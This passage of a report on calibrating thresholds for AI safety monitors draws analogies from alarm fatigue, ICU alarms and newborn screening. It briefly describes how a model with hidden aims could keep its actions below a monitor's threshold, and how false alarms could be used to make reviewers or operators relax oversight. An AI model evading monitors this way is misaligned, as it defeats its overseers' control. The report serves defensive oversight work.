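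The largest errors come from probes on models that read images as well as text. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports results for thresholds set on one dataset, with a target false-positive rate of 5%, and then used on another. The rate was too high in 9 of 16 configurations for a Qwen model and in 11 of 16 for SmolVLM2, reaching 79% and 67% in the worst cases. The other configurations met the target, so a threshold from another dataset may work, but the operator can't know without testing it. Resetting the thresholds on harmless items from the new dataset worked in every configuration, but it required labels for the new items and does not guarantee the same rate on later traffic.

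An operator with several models also has to choose which harmless work to calibrate on. If all models perform the same test tasks, their thresholds are comparable, but their false-positive rates in use will differ because their users give them different work. Calibrating each model on its own traffic equalizes those rates. It also gives a higher threshold to a model whose users often give it harmless work that looks suspicious, so the monitor misses more of that model's misconduct.

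### Noticing that traffic has changed

A change in traffic often shows up in the scores before anyone has labelled new items. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a statistical check that compares a classifier's recent scores with earlier ones. Across four classifiers and five kinds of shift, the check detected 87% of the shifts without a false alarm on matching traffic that had not shifted. With a window of 100 scores, it took about 40 steps on average to detect a shift.

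Such a check also needs to be calibrated on representative traffic. Without recalibration, Leong found that its false alarms rose 5.4-fold on the varied traffic of a real service. The check also detects changes in harmless work better than changes in conduct. If model A began to misbehave ten times as often, only about one score in a window of 100 would come from a bad transcript, too few to change the distribution noticeably.

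Severe shifts are easier to detect. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) describes agents that classify network traffic and return a set of plausible labels for each input. Under the conditions assumed in calibration, this set should rarely be empty. When the agents received traffic from a different dataset, it was empty for 96% to 100% of inputs in each of the 12 tests. Without knowing any of the correct labels, an operator could have seen from the empty sets that the calibration no longer applied.

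However, some monitors treat unfamiliar traffic as harmful even when it isn't. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) trains monitors only on safe examples and flags inputs whose activations are unlike them. This method needs no examples of attacks. On six models, one version had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.94, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for a probe trained on labelled harmful examples. Because new kinds of harmless work are also unlike the safe examples, these monitors could be especially prone to false alarms when users change what they do.

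Regular recalibration on recent traffic addresses most of these problems if someone removes the bad items first. Audits of live traffic can show whether the target still holds.

### Equal false-positive rates without equal protection

Even a perfectly calibrated false-positive rate doesn't give two models the same protection. Monitors that read user requests are meant to stop harmful answers, but the monitored model refuses many harmful requests by itself. The monitor therefore prevents harm only when it flags a harmful request that the model would otherwise have answered.

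Karne measured the difference by sending 647 harmful requests to Google's Gemma 4 31B, eight times each. A request counted as answered if at least one of the eight replies gave the requested help. Karne then compared how well seven monitors, at their 1% WildChat thresholds, detected answered and refused requests. The table covers the version of the requests that the model answered most often, with 340 answered and 307 refused.

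| Monitor | Detection of refused requests | Detection of answered requests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |

All seven monitors detected refused requests more often than answered ones. Karne attributes this to the model and the monitors relying on similar signs of harm, so that they tend to overlook the same requests. The AUROC does little to reveal this problem. The attention probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but missed 78% of the requests that the model answered.

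Karne's data suggest that the monitors' lower scores are not fully explained by the model answering milder requests, which would deserve lower scores. For the four text classifiers combined, the ratio was above 1 in each of eight categories of harm, although it was below 1 for some classifiers in some categories. Human annotators also rated nearly all of a sample of the model's answers as harmful.

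Changing the false-positive target did not remove the gap. Raising it from 0.1% to 10% lowered the average ratio for the text classifiers from 3.5 to 1.7, but the ratio stayed above 1 for every monitor. When two monitors shared a 1% false-positive budget and either could raise the alarm, no pair did better than the best single monitor.

The value of an alarm depends on the model it protects. A second model, Qwen3-32B, answered 482 of the 647 requests. Qwen3Guard reads only the request, so it gave both models identical scores and flagged the same 40%, about 259 requests. From Karne's figures, Gemma answered about 88 of the flagged requests and Qwen3-32B answered about 175. Among the requests the monitor missed, Gemma answered about 252 and Qwen3-32B about 307. The threshold, false-positive rate and flag rate were the same for both models, but an alarm was about twice as likely to prevent a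 harmful answer from Qwen3-32B as from Gemma.

The fixed-risk rule for a monitor that blocks requests should therefore use the probability that a request is harmful and that the model would answer it. Alarms on refused requests can still be useful, for example to identify a user who keeps trying. An operator can estimate how often a model answers by following Karne's procedure, which requires a few thousand replies from each model and a reliable way to judge them.

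## Alarm fatigue in laboratory experiments and hospitals

Alarm fatigue, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect, makes people ignore alarms or respond to them late after many false ones. If the effect is strong, a false alarm weakens the response to later true alarms as well as taking up a reviewer's time, so a threshold calculated from review time alone would be too low.

### Responding only as often as alarms are true

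In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms in roughly the proportion they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The rest answered either all the alarms or none.

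Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell which alarms are true. If 75% are true and both kinds of error are equally bad, answering every alarm is right 75% of the time, while answering a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, as in the earlier examples, people should answer any alarm with more than a 1 in 101 chance of being true.

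*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) tested a wider range, from 10% to 90% true alarms. When at most half the alarms were true and participants could not check them, most participants left many alarms unanswered. The paper also cites a 1995 experiment by David Getty and others, in which people answered quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true but slowed down when only 25% were. Only 7.4% of Model A's alarms are true, well below that 25%.

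Suppose, as a worst case, that reviewers of AI transcripts open a random share of each model's alarms, equal to the share that are true (the precision). If T of N alarms are true, reviewers open T/N of the alarms and find T²/N bad transcripts on average. The table applies this to model A, which has 100 bad transcripts a week, and model B, which has 1,000.

| Rule | Model A: true alarms | Model A: found with matching | Model B: true alarms | Model B: found with matching |
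|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 1% flag rate | 79 | 6 | 675 | 456 |
| Fixed 1% false-positive rate | 80 | 6 | 800 | 358 |
| Fixed risk of 1 in 101 | 80 | 6 | 944 | 136 |

The fixed-risk rule finds the most misconduct by model B if reviewers open every alarm, but the least if the share of alarms they open matches the share that are true. The rule sets a low threshold for model B, which adds thousands of false alarms, so reviewers open a smaller share of the true ones.

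With matching, lowering a threshold helps only if the added alarms are more than half as likely to be true as the existing ones. For model A, 7.4% of existing alarms are true, but only about 1% of the added alarms would be, so a lower threshold would reduce finds. Raising the threshold from 2.33 to 3.5 would cut alarms from 1,079 a week to about 60 and increase finds from 6 to about 23. But reviewers who opened every alarm at the old threshold would find 80. If there are enough reviewers, having them open every alarm is therefore better than raising the threshold.

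### False alarms compared with misses

*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared the effects of false alarms and misses on 32 students. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. These failures occurred in 40 of the 80 test trials. One group had no alarm for the gauge, another had a perfect one, and the other two had alarms that were right in 60% of the trials. One of these alarms caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The other never sounded falsely but missed 32 failures.

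The students with many false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true one, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect alarm and 0.37 seconds for those with the alarm that missed failures, when it did sound. Students with no alarm took 0.91 seconds on comparable trials, so students responded more slowly with an alarm that caught every failure but often sounded falsely than with no alarm. The false alarms also made students worse at telling failures from normal readings.

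Even so, the students responded to 93% of the true alarms and only 35% of the false ones. Someone who matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true (40 of 72), without checking, would have responded to 56% of both kinds. Dixon and colleagues infer from the slow responses that the students checked the gauge before they pressed the key, so most of the harm came from delay. Delay matters little for a weekly review, but a lot if the alarm is meant to stop an agent before it finishes a harmful action.

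The experiment was small, with about eight students in each group. The alarm with false positives also sounded nine times as often as the one with misses, and Dixon and colleagues suggest that the interruptions themselves may have caused some of the harm. Which kind of error is more harmful is unsettled and probably depends on the task. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) judged misses to be more harmful, although they also found that pilots complied less as false alerts increased.

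### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

The clearest evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied 495 alerts warning controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Of these alerts, 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centers. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that controllers responded more slowly. A conference version covering five facilities, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), also found that aircraft did not lose their required separation more often at facilities with more false alerts.

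One likely reason is that controllers watch the aircraft anyway. They often changed a flight path before the alert sounded. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control*, found the same pattern at the US Federal Aviation Administration. Controllers did not respond to most alerts, and when they did act, they usually did so before the alert sounded. Controllers can safely leave an alert unanswered when it confirms what they already know.

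Manzey and colleagues' later experiments support this explanation. Participants ignored far fewer alarms when they could check whether an alarm was true, even though checking took time from another task. The benefit remained when checking took more work, but giving participants an additional task affected it. There is a similar hint in the air traffic data, where controllers complied less with alerts about conflicts that were hard to visualize.

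The alerts were also fairly precise. More than half were true, and 42% were true even at the highest false-alert rate, compared with 7.4% of model A's alarms. A comparison of five facilities could also easily miss a modest effect. Allendoerfer and colleagues still warn that frequent nuisance alerts may desensitize controllers.

Someone who reviews AI transcripts can check an alarm, as Manzey and colleagues' participants could, by reading the transcript. But unlike an air traffic controller watching aircraft, the reviewer has usually not been watching the model before the alarm. Checking protects against the cry-wolf effect only if the reviewer has time to do it. If a language model does the first review and sees each alarm separately, earlier false alarms can't affect its response, though it can still make mistakes.

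### Alarms in intensive care

Hospital monitors sound an alarm when a measurement such as heart rate crosses a limit, or when software detects an abnormal heart rhythm. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) in March 2013. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 a day for each occupied bed. Model A's monitor raises about 154 alarms a day in total, though checking a transcript can take much longer than checking a patient.

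Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 alarms for six serious heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false, so precision was about 11%. Pairs of them agreed on 95% of a random sample of 300 alarms. Drew and colleagues call the 88.8% a false-positive rate, but this report uses that term for the share of harmless occasions that trigger an alarm. That rate can't be calculated from their data because they lack a count of the harmless occasions that triggered no alarm.

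One patient accounted for 5,725 of the judged alarms, or 45%. This patient's heart signal was weak in six of the seven available recordings, or leads, and the software undercounted heartbeats even though the seventh lead was clear enough. Even if all 5,725 of these alarms were false, about 80% of the others were false too, so the high share of false alarms does not depend on this patient. The share of false alarms also varied by alarm type, from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a lethal rhythm, to 97% for ventricular bradycardia, a slow rhythm.

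True alarms were often of little use as well. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, only 12 were for episodes that lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment. These counts exclude one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. A monitor for AI misconduct could have the same problem if it correctly flagged many minor violations that nobody would act on.

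In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) measured how staff responded to alarms, which the UCSF study did not. They filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients at a children's hospital for 210 hours, and counted an alarm as actionable if it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. Only 12.9% of alarms about patients' conditions were actionable in intensive care, and 1.0% on a general ward.

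Bonafide and colleagues studied 647 potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room. They compared how long nurses took to respond with how many non-actionable alarms had come from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: minutes until nurses had answered 50% and 75% of alarms | Ward: minutes until nurses had answered 50% and 75% of alarms |
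|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6, 8.0 | 9.8, 17.8 |
| 30–79 | 6.3, 17.8 | 11.6, 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 16.0, 28.4 | 8.3, 57.6 |

In intensive care, the median response time rose tenfold, although the last group contained only 27 alarms. On the ward, the median was lowest in the group with the most alarms, and the difference came from the slowest responses. A statistical model fitted to all the response times estimated that they rose from 2.8 to 8.5 minutes in intensive care and from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes on the ward.

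These figures are consistent with alarm fatigue but don't prove it. The study was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or how ill the patients were, and a nurse on a busy shift may respond late for reasons unrelated to earlier alarms. The researchers first approached nurses whose patients had the most alarms, filmed only during the day on weekdays, and told the nurses about the filming. The delay may also reflect sensible learning, because the researchers counted earlier alarms from the same patient, and a nurse who has just seen 80 useless alarms from one child has good reason to expect the next one to be useless.

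A larger study by the same group supports this more favorable reading. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the researchers filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours and found that only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. But Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses answered the actionable alarms in under a minute on average, and responded fastest to lethal heart rhythms. They were also faster when they had only one patient or when no family member was present, and slightly slower with each hour of a shift. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) also lists fatigue and the severity of a patient's condition among the influences on response.

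The researchers told HealthDay that the delays had not threatened any of the 100 patients. This is limited reassurance because the study included only 50 actionable alarms. If nurses answered one actionable alarm in 100 dangerously late, a study with 50 actionable alarms would include no such case about 60% of the time. The nurses could also use what they knew about each child to guess which alarms mattered. Reviewers of AI transcripts can make similar guesses only if the alarm comes with information such as the score, the kind of misconduct suspected and what the model was able to do.

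### Limits set for each patient

Hospitals, like operators of AI monitors, must choose between shared and separate thresholds. At UCSF, every patient started with an upper heart-rate limit of 130 beats a minute and a lower limit of 50. One patient with a persistent irregular rhythm averaged 130 to 135, just above the limit. Nobody changed the settings, and the monitor raised an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. The patient's usual rate kept setting off an alarm meant for something else, as model C's writing style did in the earlier example, although a heart rate of 130, unlike a writing style, is a medical problem.

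Separate limits help only if staff set them well. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* (Fidler, Pelter and colleagues, 2017) examined the 337 UCSF patients who had heart-rate alarms. Staff adjusted the limits for 51% of them, after a median of 17.9 hours, although a nursing association recommends doing so within one hour. The median rate was 0.46 alarms an hour before the first adjustment and 0.65 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

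Most changes were too small to matter. The median adjustment raised the upper limit by five beats per minute and lowered the lower limit by one. In one case, a nurse lowered the limit from 50 to 48 after two alarms, and the monitor raised another 41 over the next 2.6 hours because the heart rate kept dipping just below 48. The comparison has no control group, so some patients may have had more alarms afterwards because they got worse. Leaving the limits unchanged was not always a lapse, since those patients had a median of only four alarms and stayed for one day. Fidler and colleagues counted alarms but not missed deterioration, so even a large reduction in alarms would not have shown that the new limits were safe.

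In 2016, Veena Goel and colleagues at Stanford's children's hospital proposed heart-rate and breathing-rate limits for each age group and checked their safety. They set the limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles of readings from hospitalized children. This is a fixed-flag-rate rule for age groups, because the same share of each group's readings falls outside the limits. The new limits put 55.6% fewer readings out of range than the usual reference ranges did.

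They then looked back at 148 children who had needed an emergency team. In the 12 hours before the emergency, 144 had at least one out-of-range reading under the old limits and 138 under the new ones. Chart reviews found that other signs had revealed the decline of the children flagged only by the old limits. The check used readings that nurses had written down, not live alarms, and one abnormal reading within 12 hours doesn't show that an alarm would have come in time. Still, the study measured both what the looser limits would miss and how many alarms they would prevent.

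Studies of oxygen alarms often measure only how much a setting reduces alarms. Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully (2016), in *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit*, replayed 44,900 hours of readings from 962 patient records under different settings. Changing the limit from 90% oxygen saturation for 15 seconds to 88% for 25 seconds cut alarms by 62%. They also cite an earlier study of surgical patients in which lowering the limit from 90% to 88% cut alarms by 45%, and by 70% with a 15-second delay.

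With the looser setting, the share of alarms for dips that ended within a minute fell from 71% to 27%. Lansdowne and colleagues infer that a larger share of the remaining alarms may be medically important. But part of the fall is automatic, because a longer delay prevents alarms for the shortest dips. The researchers did not examine patient outcomes, and they note that looser settings could delay the response to a real emergency.

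Their results also show a drawback of loosening the limit for all patients to reduce alarms from a few: it gives up some protection for patients who caused hardly any alarms. At the stricter setting, 10% of the records contributed 57% of the overall alarm rate. At the loosest setting they examined in detail (84% for 45 seconds), 10% of the records contributed 82%.

Software can prompt nurses to adjust alarm limits for the patients who need it. Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, tested a program in a 56-bed intensive care unit. It displayed a notice when staff had silenced the same alarm five times in 30 minutes, or when a measurement had been outside its limit for more than 20% of that time. The nurse could then change the limit or close the notice.

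Alarms covered by the program fell by 4.7%, from 3.82 to 3.64 per bed per hour. Heart-rate, breathing-rate and blood-pressure alarms fell by 9% to 16%, but oxygen alarms hardly changed. The study compared the two months before the program with the two months after it and had no control group. Some of its authors worked for Philips, which makes the program. Ruppel and colleagues reviewed deaths and resuscitations and found none linked to alarm management, but this review could not detect less severe failures, such as staff noticing a patient's decline an hour late.

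### Fitting a limit to a patient who is already unwell

Setting an alarm limit from a patient's recent readings assumes that those readings are normal. Suppose a hospital set each upper heart-rate limit 20 beats per minute above the patient's average on admission. A patient who arrived with an infection and a rate of 120 would get a limit of 140. If the patient recovered to 80 and then relapsed to 120, the alarm would not sound. The limit can detect when a patient gets worse than on admission, but it misses illness that was already present then and a relapse to the same level.

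Frequent alarms can be a sign that a patient is getting worse. Lansdowne and colleagues describe how a deteriorating patient's oxygen level may hover around the limit and cross it repeatedly. The series of alarms may be important even if each one alone is a nuisance. A rule that automatically loosened the limit after repeated alarms would silence the monitor for such a patient. The program that Ruppel and colleagues tested avoids this by leaving the decision to a nurse who can examine the patient.

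A doctor checks that a patient's current heart rate is healthy before using it as the baseline. An operator who resets the threshold every week to keep a fixed flag rate makes no such check. If the model was already misbehaving when the operator first set the threshold, that misbehavior becomes part of the baseline for later weeks. Removing bad items from a calibration set serves the same purpose as the doctor's check.

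Staff can set better alarm limits when they know why a patient's readings are unusual. Fidler and colleagues discuss a patient who arrives with an irregular rhythm and a resting heart rate of 130 to 140 beats per minute. An upper limit of 150 would avoid most useless alarms and still detect a worsening. If the lower limit were raised from 50 to 100, an alarm would also sound when treatment had worked. They also suggest alarms based on trends, because a fall from 90 to 51 probably matters more than one from 51 to 49, although only the second crosses the default limit. An operator could similarly track changes in a model's scores on a fixed set of tasks, as well as setting a threshold for single transcripts.

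Limits also need to expire. In Lansdowne and colleagues' data, 61% of three-hour periods had no alarms even at the stricter setting, and many patients who had one period with frequent alarms had few for most of their stay. A limit set to suit such a period would be too loose a few hours later. UCSF's monitors returned to the default settings whenever a new patient took over a bed. A new version of an AI model is like a new patient in the same bed, so an operator should not reuse the old version's threshold without checking it.

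### Where patients and AI models differ

Hospital staff can check an alarm against evidence the alarm did not use. If a monitor reports that the heart has stopped but the blood-pressure trace still shows a pulse, the alarm is false. Using the full recordings, the UCSF researchers classified all but 15 of the 12,671 alarms as true or false. A reviewer of AI transcripts often has only the text the monitor has already scored, which may not show why the model acted as it did. Estimates of an AI monitor's precision are therefore less certain than the hospital figures.

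Doctors also know from physiology how far they can loosen an alarm limit. A heart rate of 130 means 130 beats a minute in every patient, and some rhythms are dangerous for anyone, whereas the same suspicion score can mean different things for different models. A shared default is therefore easier to defend in hospitals than in AI monitoring, but an operator who adjusts a model's threshold has no outside standard for judging when the adjustment has gone too far.

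The scale also differs. A badly chosen limit endangers one patient, whom a nurse will probably see within hours, while a bad threshold for model A affects 100,000 transcripts a week. This volume also lets an operator measure false alarms far more accurately than a nurse can from a few hours with one patient.

Finally, none of the hospital studies tested alarms against deliberate evasion or manipulation. Patients have no reason to keep their heart rate just below an alarm limit, but a model pursuing hidden aims might keep its actions below the threshold. An attacker might also trigger false alarms until reviewers stopped reading them or the operator loosened the threshold, so an operator should find out what caused a run of false alarms before loosening the threshold in response.

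## Screening programmes with cutoffs set by rate or by risk

A screening laboratory tests a whole population for a rare disease and sends anyone with a high reading for a further test. Like the operator of an AI monitor, its staff must choose a cutoff, but they later learn of many of the cases the test missed, because those people tend to fall ill. Most of the studies of hospital alarms counted false alarms and had no such record of misses.

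### Why laboratories let a cutoff float

Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease that damages the lungs and digestion. To screen newborns for it, laboratories first measure immunoreactive trypsinogen (IRT), a protein from the pancreas, in dried blood from the baby's heel. *Missed Cystic Fibrosis Newborn Screening Cases due to Immunoreactive Trypsinogen Levels* (Kharrazi, Sacramento and colleagues, 2022) reports that affected babies have about ten times the normal level. In most US states, a sample above the cutoff gets a DNA test, so the IRT test works like the first stage of a cascade.

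Readings also shift for reasons unrelated to the disease. IRT reagent kits differ from lot to lot. IRT also breaks down in warm blood spots, which lowers readings in summer, especially when a sample waits over a long weekend. Under a fixed cutoff, the share of babies flagged therefore changes with the kit and the weather. A floating cutoff reapplies the fixed-flag-rate rule each day or week, flagging the top few per cent of the samples tested in that period.

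The best argument for setting cutoffs by rate comes from newborn screening for cystic fibrosis in California. *Cystic Fibrosis Screening Efficacy and Seasonal Variation in California* (Sciortino, Graham and colleagues, 2024) found that the state's fixed cutoff for the blood marker IRT flagged about 1.4% of babies in summer and 1.8% in winter, but found no evidence that the disease itself varied with the season. The summer dip therefore came from the measurement. The cutoff also missed 5.6% of affected babies screened in summer and autumn, compared with 1.4% in winter and spring.

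The US Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's guideline, *Cystic Fibrosis Newborn Screening* (McGarry, Raraigh and colleagues, 2025), recommends floating cutoffs over fixed ones. It cites Kharrazi and colleagues' survey of 13 states, where fixed cutoffs missed 3.48% of cases and floating ones missed 2.36%. It also cites Colorado, where a floating cutoff at the 96th percentile would have caught seven of eight babies missed at a fixed cutoff of 60 nanograms per millilitre.

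Neither comparison isolates the effect of a floating cutoff. The survey also found more misses where cutoffs were higher, from 2.54% of cases with cutoffs below the 96th percentile to 4.55% with cutoffs at the 99th or above. Its data allowed only one factor to be compared at a time. Colorado's proposed rule combined the floating cutoff with a fixed cutoff of 50, which was lower than the old one. McGarry and colleagues call their recommendations consensus opinion because the studies were few and of limited quality.

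### Resetting the cutoff daily, weekly or with each kit

Sciortino and colleagues compared the rules at the same flag rate. California's "fixed" cutoff also depends on a rate, but over a much longer period. When a new kit arrives, the programme picks a concentration that should flag about 1.6% of babies over a year, and normally keeps it for as long as the kit is in use. The researchers replayed results from 7.4 million babies screened from 2007 to 2022, calculating floating cutoffs separately for each of five laboratories.

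| Cutoff | Affected babies below the cutoff | Change in DNA tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed for each kit, about 1.6% (actual) | 36 | – |
| Top 1.6% each week | 43 | −3% |
| Top 1.6% each day | 58 | +7% |
| Top 3% each week | 25 | +82% |
| Top 3% each day | 30 | +91% |
| Top 4% each week | 20 | +142% |
| Top 4% each day | 21 | +151% |

The daily 1.6% cutoff would have caught two of the 36 babies and missed 24 others whom the fixed cutoff caught. The likely reason is that each laboratory tested only about 260 babies a day on average, so the top 1.6% was about four babies. Very small babies and those who had a stressful birth often have high IRT without the disease, and a few of them on one day can raise the cutoff for everyone else. The top 1.6% of a week's samples is about 29 babies, and the weekly cutoff missed only eight that the fixed cutoff caught.

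The replay is somewhat biased towards the fixed cutoff. Every baby above that cutoff had a DNA test, but affected babies below it were counted only if a doctor later diagnosed them. The daily cutoff might therefore have caught more than two additional babies, but it would need to have caught another 22 undiscovered cases to match the fixed cutoff.

Floating cutoffs missed fewer affected babies than the fixed one only when they flagged many more babies. The weekly 3% cutoff would have caught 11 more affected babies but required 100,629 more DNA tests, or about 9,100 for each additional baby caught. The existing cutoff needs about 130 tests for each affected baby it flags. Whether the additional tests are worthwhile depends on how serious the consequences of a late diagnosis are, which a target flag rate doesn't take into account.

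Many misses would also occur under any reasonable cutoff. Half of those in Kharrazi and colleagues' survey had readings below 40, around the 80th percentile, so catching them would mean flagging about one newborn in five. These very low readings were more common in hot seasons, after Saturday births and in states whose laboratories could close for three or more days in a row. The researchers suggest insulated containers and shorter closures. In California, 44 of the 80 known misses happened after the IRT test had flagged the baby, so changing the cutoff could not have prevented them.

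Georgia is another exception to the case for floating cutoffs. In *Evaluating Georgia's Cystic Fibrosis Newborn Screening Algorithm to Inform Improvement Recommendations*, Truitt, Barr and colleagues (2025) found that readings varied with the kit and the season, as that case assumes. But a daily cutoff at the 95th or 96th percentile would have caught none of the four babies whom the IRT test missed from 2018 to 2022.

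A cutoff that nobody checks is risky too. California's programme began using a new kit that gave lower readings in May 2017 but kept its old cutoff of 67. Over the next two months, it missed two babies whose readings were just below 67. It then lowered the cutoff to 63 and began checking the flag rate every month.

Truitt and colleagues preferred a hybrid, which flags a baby whose reading is above either the day's 96th percentile or a fixed level of 60. The fixed level ensures that babies with readings above 60 are flagged even on days when the percentile is unusually high. In 2022 this rule would have sent 6,929 samples for DNA testing, compared with 8,352 under the existing cutoff of 55.

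An AI monitor could use the same safeguard to stop a model from raising its own threshold indefinitely by misbehaving more. The fixed 1% flag rate produces 1,000 alarms a week for model B, and adding a backup at model A's threshold of 2.36 would increase that to about 1,700. The backup is useful only if the same score means roughly the same thing for both models, which was not true of model C.

### Groups with different readings and different disease rates

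England screens newborns for cystic fibrosis under one national IRT cutoff policy, with the cutoff set at the 99.5th percentile and reviewed every quarter. *The Variation in IRT in Different Ethnic Groups in England* (Greenfield, Tetlow and colleagues, 2026) reports that percentile separately for each ethnic group. On one type of analyser, it was 52.6 micrograms per litre for White British babies and 69.3 for Black African babies. A shared cutoff therefore flags Black African babies more often, although cystic fibrosis is much rarer among them. Among flagged babies with a clear outcome, 526 of 847 White British babies (62%) had the disease, compared with two of 15 Black African babies (13%).

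Black African babies have higher readings when healthy and are less likely to have the disease, so a fixed-risk rule would set a higher cutoff for them. Equalizing flag rates would also raise their cutoff, but probably by less, because it corrects for the higher readings and not for the lower disease rate.

Raising the cutoff could, however, leave more sick babies undetected. In Kharrazi and colleagues' survey, screening missed 9.2% of cases among Black newborns and 2.9% among White newborns because their IRT readings were low. The survey included only 63 misses in total, but the gap suggests that readings are not raised as much in Black babies with the disease as they are in healthy Black babies, relative to White babies in the same condition. McGarry and colleagues want programmes to detect 95% of cases in every major ancestral group, a goal that may conflict with a single risk cutoff.

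Greenfield and colleagues decided against separate cutoffs by ethnicity because families report it themselves, babies of mixed heritage might need intermediate values, and the laboratories would struggle to keep percentiles accurate for small groups. They propose telling doctors about the differences instead, so that families receive better advice after a positive result.

Someone calibrating an AI monitor on harmless transcripts faces the same uncertainty about how bad transcripts score. Model C's threshold could rise by 0.5 without reducing detection because the model's style raised the scores of its harmless and bad transcripts equally. If the style had raised only the harmless scores, the same adjustment would have cut detection from 80% to about 63%.

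### Down syndrome and the age of mothers

Prenatal screening for Down syndrome in England uses a fixed-risk rule. *Screening for Down’s syndrome, Edwards’ syndrome and Patau’s syndrome*, the NHS guidance updated in April 2026, describes a combined test that uses the mother's age, two substances in her blood and an ultrasound measurement of fluid at the back of the fetus's neck. Software starts with the chance of Down syndrome for a woman of her age and adjusts it using the measurements. If the chance is 1 in 150 or more, the result is classed as higher-chance, and the woman can choose a DNA test on her own blood, an invasive test such as amniocentesis, or no further test.

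The cutoff is the same for everyone, but the evidence needed to reach it depends on age. The guidance gives the chance of Down syndrome at 16 weeks of pregnancy as 1 in 1,500 for a woman aged 20, 1 in 900 at 30 and 1 in 100 at 40. To reach 1 in 150, the measurements must have a likelihood ratio of about 10 at age 20 and 6 at 30, but only 0.7 at 40. A woman aged 40 therefore gets a higher-chance result unless her measurements lower her chance by about a third. These ratios are approximate because the cutoff refers to the chance at birth, not at 16 weeks.

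Older women therefore have more false positives. At one fetal medicine centre that used a cutoff of 1 in 200, the combined test flagged 13.0% of unaffected pregnancies in women aged 36 or over and 4.1% in younger women. It detected about 95% of affected pregnancies in both groups.

The number of higher-chance results also grows as the average age of mothers rises. *Changes in maternal age in England and Wales* reports that the share of births to mothers aged 35 or over rose from 9% in 1989 to 19% in 2003, while the number of pregnancies with Down syndrome rose from 954 to 1,440. To keep its flag rate constant despite such a change, a programme would have to set a higher risk cutoff for offering further tests.

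Modelled figures in *Distribution of nuchal translucency in antenatal screening for Down's syndrome* indicate how much a change of cutoff matters. For the combined test at 11 weeks:

| Risk cutoff | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Affected to unaffected pregnancies among positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 74% | 0.79% | 1 to 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 1.6% | 1 to 9 |
| 1 in 150 | 82% | 2.4% | 1 to 13 |
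| 1 in 300 | 87% | 4.5% | 1 to 23 |

Suppose a programme moved its cutoff from 1 in 150 to 1 in 100 because the average age of mothers had risen. It would no longer offer further tests to a woman with a 1 in 120 chance, even though her own chance had not changed.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *New cut-off values for screening of trisomy 21, 18*, nevertheless looked for separate cutoffs for older women to reduce invasive testing, using data from 12,739 older and 197,101 younger women. If the calculated risks are accurate, a stricter cutoff for older women denies them tests that younger women with the same risk receive. Separate cutoffs would be easier to defend if the software overestimated the risk for older women, though correcting the software would be better.

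### Using the flag rate to check the laboratory

England's Down syndrome programme also monitors its flag rate, which it calls the screen-positive rate. According to *Down's syndrome screening quality assurance support service*, auditors analyse each laboratory's data every six months, and the analysis includes a standardized screen-positive rate. This is an estimate of the rate the laboratory would have if its patients had a reference distribution of ages. It helps auditors avoid mistaking a high raw rate caused by many older patients for poor measurement. *DQASS Cycle 25 report*, which covers 20 laboratories and about 253,000 tests, gives an overall rate of 2.8%.

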